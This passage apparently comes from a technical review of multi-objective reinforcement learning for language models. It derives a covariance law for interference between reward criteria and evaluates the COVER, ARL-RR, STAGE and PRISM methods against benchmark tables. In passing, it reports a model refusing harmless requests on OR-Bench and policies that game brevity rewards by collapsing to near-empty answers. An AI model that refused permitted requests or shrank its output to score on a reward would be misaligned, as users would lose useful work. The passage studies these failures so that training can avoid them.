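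Suppose no response can meet one criterion, but the judge passes 5% of responses on it at random. Half of the responses meet a second criterion, which the judge scores correctly. If the verdicts are independent and the criteria have equal weights, the false passes produce 16% of the variance in the reward. Weights of (1 − p)², where p is a criterion's pass rate, raise that share to 71%, so most of the training signal is noise. POW3R's long-run factors would lower the share to 8%, because verdicts on the impossible criterion hardly vary. But if the judge decides a criterion by coin toss, the verdicts vary as much as possible and POW3R gives that criterion the highest weight.

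Huang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that judging errors carry over into the weights, as do Tyagi and colleagues. In POW3R's training, the judge agreed with a stronger reference model on 91.4% of verdicts. Yazdani and colleagues tested the effect of errors on fixed responses by corrupting verdicts on 30% of the criteria. On every dataset and at every level of corruption, their item-response reward gave advantages closer to the error-free ones than POW3R or DIVA did.

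A developer can check for this problem by having people review the criteria with the most weight late in training. If good responses keep failing one of them, the criterion or its judge may need fixing. Lowering the criterion's weight would hide the fault, and a headroom rule would increase that weight.

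## Interference between criteria measured during training

The reweighting rules in the previous section depend on how well the policy meets each criterion, not on whether an update that raises the total will also raise the score on a given criterion. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) derive a condition for when it will. They also measure how often training on a combined reward improves some criteria while others get worse, which they call cross-objective interference. They count a criterion as affected if its score falls from its peak by more than 15% of the range it covered, and by more than a noise threshold, while another criterion improves.

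### The covariance law

The derivation starts from the drift-penalised update described earlier. If s is a response's total and η is a small step size, one update changes the response's probability to

old probability × exp(η·s) / average of exp(η·s)

For small η, this is approximately

old probability × (1 + η·(s − average s))

Responses with above-average totals gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by the score r on one criterion and adding over all responses gives

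change in average r ≈ η × (average of r·s − average r × average s)

The expression in brackets is the covariance of r and s. To first order, a criterion improves if responses with higher totals also tend to score higher on it, and gets worse if they tend to score lower. With many prompts, the covariance within each prompt is averaged over all of them.

For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into pairwise terms, as in the earlier formula for overlapping criteria:

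Cov(rᵢ, s) = wᵢ·Var(rᵢ) + Σ wⱼ·Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The sum runs over the other criteria. The first term is never negative, so a criterion's score falls only if its negative covariances with other criteria outweigh its own variance.

The law holds for any total, not only a weighted sum. When responses to a prompt have similar scores, a separable total behaves like a weighted sum with effective weights wⱼ·f′(rⱼ). A saturating function therefore changes the weight on each pairwise covariance but not the covariances themselves. It gives more weight to a weak criterion's own variance, which makes a negative result less likely.

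Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that has only two possible responses. Suppose one is correct but long and unstructured, and the other is wrong but short and clearly laid out. With pass/fail scores and weights of one third, the correct response earns 0.33 and the wrong one 0.67. If the policy gives the wrong response 20% of the time, the covariance between accuracy and the total is

0.2 × 0.8 × (1 − 0) × (0.33 − 0.67) = −0.053

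Accuracy's own variance contributes +0.053 to the predicted change in average accuracy, and clarity and conciseness contribute −0.053 each. One update with η = 1 lowers average accuracy from 0.80 to 0.74, close to what the law predicts. Ten updates lower it to about 0.12, while the total rises throughout.

An accuracy weight above one half would reverse the sign. So would a veto that sets the total to zero when the answer is wrong. With such a veto and no negative totals, r·s always equals s, so the covariance is

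average s × (1 − average r)

which can't be negative. The same holds for every criterion under an all-or-nothing total. This may help explain why accuracy rose when Liu and colleagues gave the length reward in their GDPO experiments only for correct answers.

### Nine algorithms on mathematics problems

Lu and Jiang tested nine algorithms, nine models and six datasets, though not in every combination. Five of the algorithms combine rewards: an equally weighted sum, a sum with changing weights, a Lagrangian method that treats some criteria as constraints, the smooth Tchebycheff total and a method called PAMA. The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) compute a gradient for each criterion and then combine them. Most runs used REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO.

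The fullest comparison uses MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with three pass/fail criteria. Accuracy requires the final answer to match the reference. Clarity requires a boxed answer and signs of step-by-step structure, such as two numbered items. Conciseness requires the response to be shorter than the average response in training so far.

Lu and Jiang ran the nine algorithms, plus one of their own, on three small models. Of these 30 runs, 19 showed interference, 18 of them on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy was the criterion that got worse in all 19. On the instruction-tuned version, every algorithm except PAMA, which barely changed the model, left accuracy below its starting value of 0.48. When they repeated the experiment with GRPO, 21 of the 30 runs showed interference, all but one of them on the same two models.

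Accuracy also fell on two larger models, from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B and from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama-3.1-8B, but it rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B. Each of these runs used only one algorithm, either the plain sum or the sum with changing weights.

To check whether combining the criteria caused the loss, Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each criterion alone. The table shows averages over three runs.

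| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equally weighted sum | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

Accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak when it was the only criterion trained and by 0.141 when it was trained with the other two, so most of the larger drop comes from combining the criteria. Training on accuracy alone had already raised clarity to 0.893, so the clarity reward added little, and the policy mainly gained brevity in exchange for the lost accuracy.

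The definition of conciseness probably made this worse. The standard tightens as answers get shorter, so no length stays short enough. None of the runs used a fixed limit of, say, 500 tokens, which would stop rewarding cuts below that point, as diminishing returns are meant to do.

The other clear cases also involve shrinking outputs. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as average length fell from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, news summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while faithfulness, measured as word overlap with the reference, rose. The easier mathematics problems in GSM8K and the safety prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF showed no interference. The study provides strong evidence that rewarding brevity can make outputs lose substance, but weaker evidence about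 other combinations of criteria.

### How the non-linear total did

Only the smooth Tchebycheff total is designed to favour the weakest criterion through the shape of the reward. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with it ended at 0.44 accuracy, level with the Lagrangian method and slightly above the 0.42 reached with Lu and Jiang's method. Its accuracy had still fallen by at least 0.10 from its peak, and its answers were three to four times as long as those produced with Lu and Jiang's method. On Qwen3-1.7B, the weighted sum was the only one of the ten methods to show interference, with accuracy falling 0.20 from its peak. Each result comes from a single run.

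On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, training with the smooth Tchebycheff total made the policy collapse to one-token answers. The three criteria were following the instructions, conciseness and "helpfulness", which was measured by word count, with full marks at 150 words. The one-token answers scored 1.0 for conciseness, 0.24 for following instructions and zero for helpfulness. Training with the weighted sum kept all three scores above 0.69. It's unclear why training on a total built around the worst criterion would lead to answers that score zero on one of the criteria.

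These results give a developer little reason to expect the smooth Tchebycheff total to prevent interference reliably. They don't test gentler separable curves. Such curves couldn't have helped on MATH-500, because the criteria there are pass/fail and the curves would only change their weights.

### Where the law's predictions fail

The covariance law describes an idealised update that can change the probability of each response separately. Lu and Jiang compared its predictions with the changes in test scores under the equally weighted sum. The covariances in the table are averages over training, multiplied by 100.

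| Criterion | Average covariance | Prompts with negative covariance | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 1.44 | 0% | +0.77 |
| MBPP tests passed | 0.81 | 0% | −0.14 |
| XSum coverage | 0.04 | 2% | −0.19 |
| IFEval helpfulness | 0.03 | 42% | −0.04 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | −0.01 | 29% | +0.33 |

Lu and Jiang present helpfulness on IFEval as a case that the law flags, because the covariance was negative for 42% of prompts and the score didn't improve. But the law uses the average covariance, which was slightly positive. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average covariance for helpfulness was slightly negative, and the score rose from 0.39 to 0.72.

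The MBPP and XSum rows are harder to reconcile with the law, since both criteria got worse despite positive average covariance. Accuracy on MATH-500 also fell from its peak, although almost no prompts had a negative covariance. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the law covering only a single update. That can't be the whole explanation, because small updates that each raise a criterion should add up to an increase. The averages may hide a period of negative covariance. Real updates also change parameters that all responses share, so learning to shorten the answer to one prompt can shorten the answers to others where the extra length was useful.

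Conflicting gradients don't seem to explain the declines either. In the three models that Lu and Jiang checked, the gradients of the separate criteria mostly pointed in similar or unrelated directions, so there would have been little conflict to remove. Removing the conflicting parts of gradients accounted for most of PASTA's benefit in the robot experiments.

Lu and Jiang also propose a theory of why interference affects some models more. It defines a constant μ that, if positive, guarantees that training can't stall far from the best total. A small μ is meant to explain why a model learns only the easy criteria. Under the theory's own assumptions, however, μ can't be positive. The theory caps each token's probability at 1 − ε, so the best response of L tokens has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᴸ. With this bound, the positive part of the formula for μ is smaller than the negative part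 for every model and every response length. The guarantee therefore never applies, and the difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 remains unexplained.

Answer length is a partial explanation. Qwen3-8B still wrote about 650 tokens per answer after training, while the other large models wrote about 100. But the policy trained only on clarity wrote over 1,000 tokens and had an accuracy of 0.134, so long answers don't guarantee accuracy.

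### COVER

Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, keeps the weighted sum and raises a criterion's weight when its covariance is too low. After each update it measures the covariance between the criterion's scores and the advantages the responses received, and takes a running average. It then changes the weight by the rule

log-weight ← log-weight + rate × max(0, target − running average)

Weights never fall, though a criterion's share of the total can shrink as others grow.

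On MATH-500 with the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, COVER's best setting raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and reduced the fall from peak accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101, but conciseness dropped from 0.959 to 0.859. This setting used a target of 0.40 for accuracy, far above the usual covariance of 0.05 to 0.16, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step until it made up 74% of the total. Targets of 0.05 to 0.15 brought no clear improvement. A developer might therefore get the same result from a schedule that steadily raises the accuracy weight and ignores covariance.

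A test on IFEval gives some support for adapting the weights during training. COVER, which adapts them, scored 0.714 for following instructions, compared with 0.676 when the weights were fixed at COVER's average values. But the fixed weights gave a higher score for helpfulness, 0.764 compared with 0.729.

COVER did better when a criterion declined slowly. On MBPP, it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, though conciseness was again lower. On XSum, coverage lost nearly half its value within ten steps, while its share of the weight rose only from 33% to 35%. The share reached 68% by the end of training, but coverage finished at 0.053, compared with 0.054 under the plain sum, and faithfulness was lower. With Qwen2.5-7B, only a target of 0.10 both reliably reduced the accuracy loss and finished above the plain sum.

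COVER's controller responds to a mastered criterion as it does to a neglected one, because when nearly all responses pass, the scores hardly vary and the covariance is close to zero. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness started at 0.999 and stayed there, yet COVER raised its weight at every step until it had 71% of the total. Raising the weight did no harm, but a headroom rule would have lowered it.

### Conflicting kinds of rubric

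Criteria other than brevity can also conflict. In a test for Rubicon, Huang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B only on rubrics for creativity and empathy, and another only on rubrics for following instructions. The creativity-trained model lost 6.0 points on Collie, which tests writing under constraints, and 5.9 on IFEval. The instruction-trained model lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence.

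Huang and colleagues call this the seesaw effect and conclude that mixing all the rubrics in one run would intensify it. The test shows that training on one kind of rubric can damage the qualities measured by another, but those qualities weren't in the reward, and including them might have protected them. Huang and colleagues say that joint training often reduced overall performance, but give no figures. They instead trained on instructions first and creativity second. The final model gained 4.5 points on Collie and 6.2 on EQ-Bench3, with only a small loss on IFEval. Without results from a joint run for comparison, the benefit of the staging is unknown.

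### Training criteria in turn

In March 2026, Lan and colleagues took the separation further with ARL-RR, which never adds the groups of criteria together. It takes the same five groups of HealthBench criteria as their variance test and trains on one group per epoch. On 1,000 held-out prompts, it scored higher than a weighted sum with all four sizes of Qwen3:

| Model | Weighted sum | One group at a time |
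|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

These are averages over five runs. The method also cut the time per training step by about half, because the judge has fewer criteria to read.

The covariance law suggests that training on the groups in turn can't remove interference by itself. An epoch on group j changes criterion i in proportion to Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ). If the updates are small, these changes add up over a full cycle to the same result as training on the sum of the groups. The advantage of taking turns must therefore come from something else. It may arise because GRPO then standardises each group's rewards separately, so a group with a small weight in the sum gets full-sized updates. The benefit of equal category weights in the POW3R experiments fits this explanation.

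The order in which the groups are used for training also matters. With Qwen3-4B, five randomly chosen orders averaged 0.712. Lan and colleagues then tried each group on 30% of the data before every epoch and continued with the best, which raised the score to 0.746. The search used each group three times in fifteen epochs, so only the order had changed. Lan and colleagues describe no separate validation set, and if the search chose groups by their scores on the final test prompts, part of the gain comes from selecting on the test data. The published results are all overall scores, so they don't show whether any group got worse while the policy trained on the others.

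### Admitting criteria in stages

*STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) adds criteria gradually and keeps the earlier ones. It first trains on all fifteen criteria for 50 steps to identify which improve slowly or erratically. It then starts again with the hardest and adds the others one at a time. It adds a new criterion when the scores on all current ones are close to their best values so far, or after 100 steps if that doesn't happen.

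The scores on the current criteria must still be combined into one total. STAGE weights each score r in proportion to exp(1 − r) before adding, which favours responses that score evenly across the criteria. Scores of (1.0, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.6) have the same mean, but the first pair earns 0.45 and the second earns 0.60.

STAGE averaged 44.8 over sixteen benchmark results with Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 39.3 for ordinary training on all criteria at once. With Llama-3-8B, STAGE averaged 62.9 and ordinary training 57.6. Nearly all of the lead comes from two results on OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. On one of them, Qwen3-0.6B scored 63.9 with STAGE and 5.5 with ordinary training. Without those two results, STAGE averages 0.4 points lower than ordinary training with Qwen3-0.6B and 1.1 points higher with Llama-3-8B. STAGE therefore seems to have fixed one serious fault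 rather than improved every quality.

Tong and colleagues also adapted a method that trains on criteria in sequence, dropping each one afterward. It lowered Qwen3-0.6B's average score from 32.8 to 6.6. Several of the benchmarks are two-way classification tasks on which the untrained model scored about 50, so scores below 10 suggest that the model had stopped giving usable answers, which forgetting alone would be unlikely to cause. ARL-RR also trains on one group of criteria at a time, but it returns to each group and did not collapse in this way.

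Each STAGE result comes from a single run. Tong and colleagues leave for future work a run that uses the same weighting but includes all fifteen criteria from the start. That run would show how much the staging adds beyond the effect of the balance-favouring total.

### Combining policies

In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (July 2026), Liang, Zhong and colleagues argue that rewards combined into one signal compete within each update, so the model does worse on every criterion than it could. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any criterion. When the model writes, the system adds up the positive policies' scores for each possible next token, with adjustable weights, and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's score. All the policies share one language model and differ in a short learned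 prefix.

Combining policies this way resembles combining rewards, despite the paper's title. If each positive policy is the best one for its own reward under a drift penalty, multiplying their probabilities gives the best policy for the weighted sum of those rewards. Dividing by the negative policy subtracts a penalty that grows when any reward is low. In theory, PRISM therefore optimises a weighted sum with a penalty for uneven responses. Its training also passes each standardised reward through a sigmoid, which is a saturating function. In practice, PRISM differs from combining rewards because each reward has its own training signal and a user can alter the trade-off without retraining.

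Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on science questions with rewards for accuracy and correct formatting. The table gives the percentage of answers on ScienceQA and the harder GPQA that were both correct and properly formatted. Multiplying the two rewards is close to conjunctive aggregation.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: ScienceQA, GPQA | Qwen2.5-1.5B: ScienceQA, GPQA | Qwen2.5-3B: ScienceQA, GPQA |
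|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewards added | 54.0, 6.3 | 76.3, 21.2 | 83.6, 27.5 |
| GRPO, rewards multiplied | 55.4, 9.6 | 74.3, 11.2 | 84.0, 24.1 |
| GDPO | 58.0, 8.7 | 76.3, 21.4 | 82.8, 26.8 |
| PRISM | 68.5, 28.4 | 76.5, 25.7 | 84.1, 28.6 |

PRISM scored highest in every comparison, but its lead was wide only with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, where it came mostly from formatting. On GPQA with that model, 81% of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with at most 28% for the other methods, while its accuracy was 33%, compared with at most 31%. An arithmetic error inflates the claimed eight-point overall lead with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Averaging the published GPQA figures in the same way as for the other methods gives PRISM 47.6 instead of 58.5, which reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

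Multiplying the rewards had no consistent advantage over adding them. It helped DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on both tests and nearly halved the GPQA result of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

PRISM needs one more policy than there are rewards, and the computation for each token grows in proportion. Like PASTA's separate gradients, PRISM suits a few fixed rewards better than long rubrics that change with every prompt, unless the developer first sorts the criteria into groups that stay the same across prompts, as ARL-RR does.

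### Do pairs interact in a stable way?

To write learning interactions into the reward, a developer would need to know which pairs of criteria help or hurt each other. The evidence suggests that these relationships change too much to record in a fixed table.

Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on clarity alone first raised its accuracy from 0.02 to a peak of about 0.48, then lowered it to 0.13. Training on accuracy raised clarity to 0.89 and kept it there. The two effects could differ, even though the covariance between clarity and accuracy is the same in both directions for a given policy, because the two runs soon produced different policies.

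Interference also depends on the task. With the same model, three criteria and weighted sum, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.08 to 0.90 and ended at 0.85, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell more than a quarter from its peak. Switching from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 removed the interference on MATH-500 under most algorithms.

A developer cannot reliably predict from the definitions of the criteria which ones will conflict. Lu and Jiang expected helpfulness and conciseness to conflict on IFEval, because helpfulness rewards length and conciseness penalises it. But when they raised the helpfulness weight from 0.33 to 0.55, helpfulness rose from 0.72 to 0.99 and conciseness from 0.90 to 0.96, while instruction following fell from 0.69 to 0.61. A policy that settles near 150 words can satisfy both helpfulness and conciseness, because conciseness only compares an answer's length with the policy's own past average.

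Value interactions, such as a reader's need for dosage instructions to be both accurate and clear, don't depend on the policy in this way, so a developer has better reason to build them into the reward as fixed terms. For interactions in learning, the trainer can compute the covariance of every pair of criteria throughout training, using scores it already has and almost no extra compute. Given the declines on MBPP and XSum, a developer would also need to track each criterion separately on held-out prompts and save checkpoints often enough to return to one from before a collapse.
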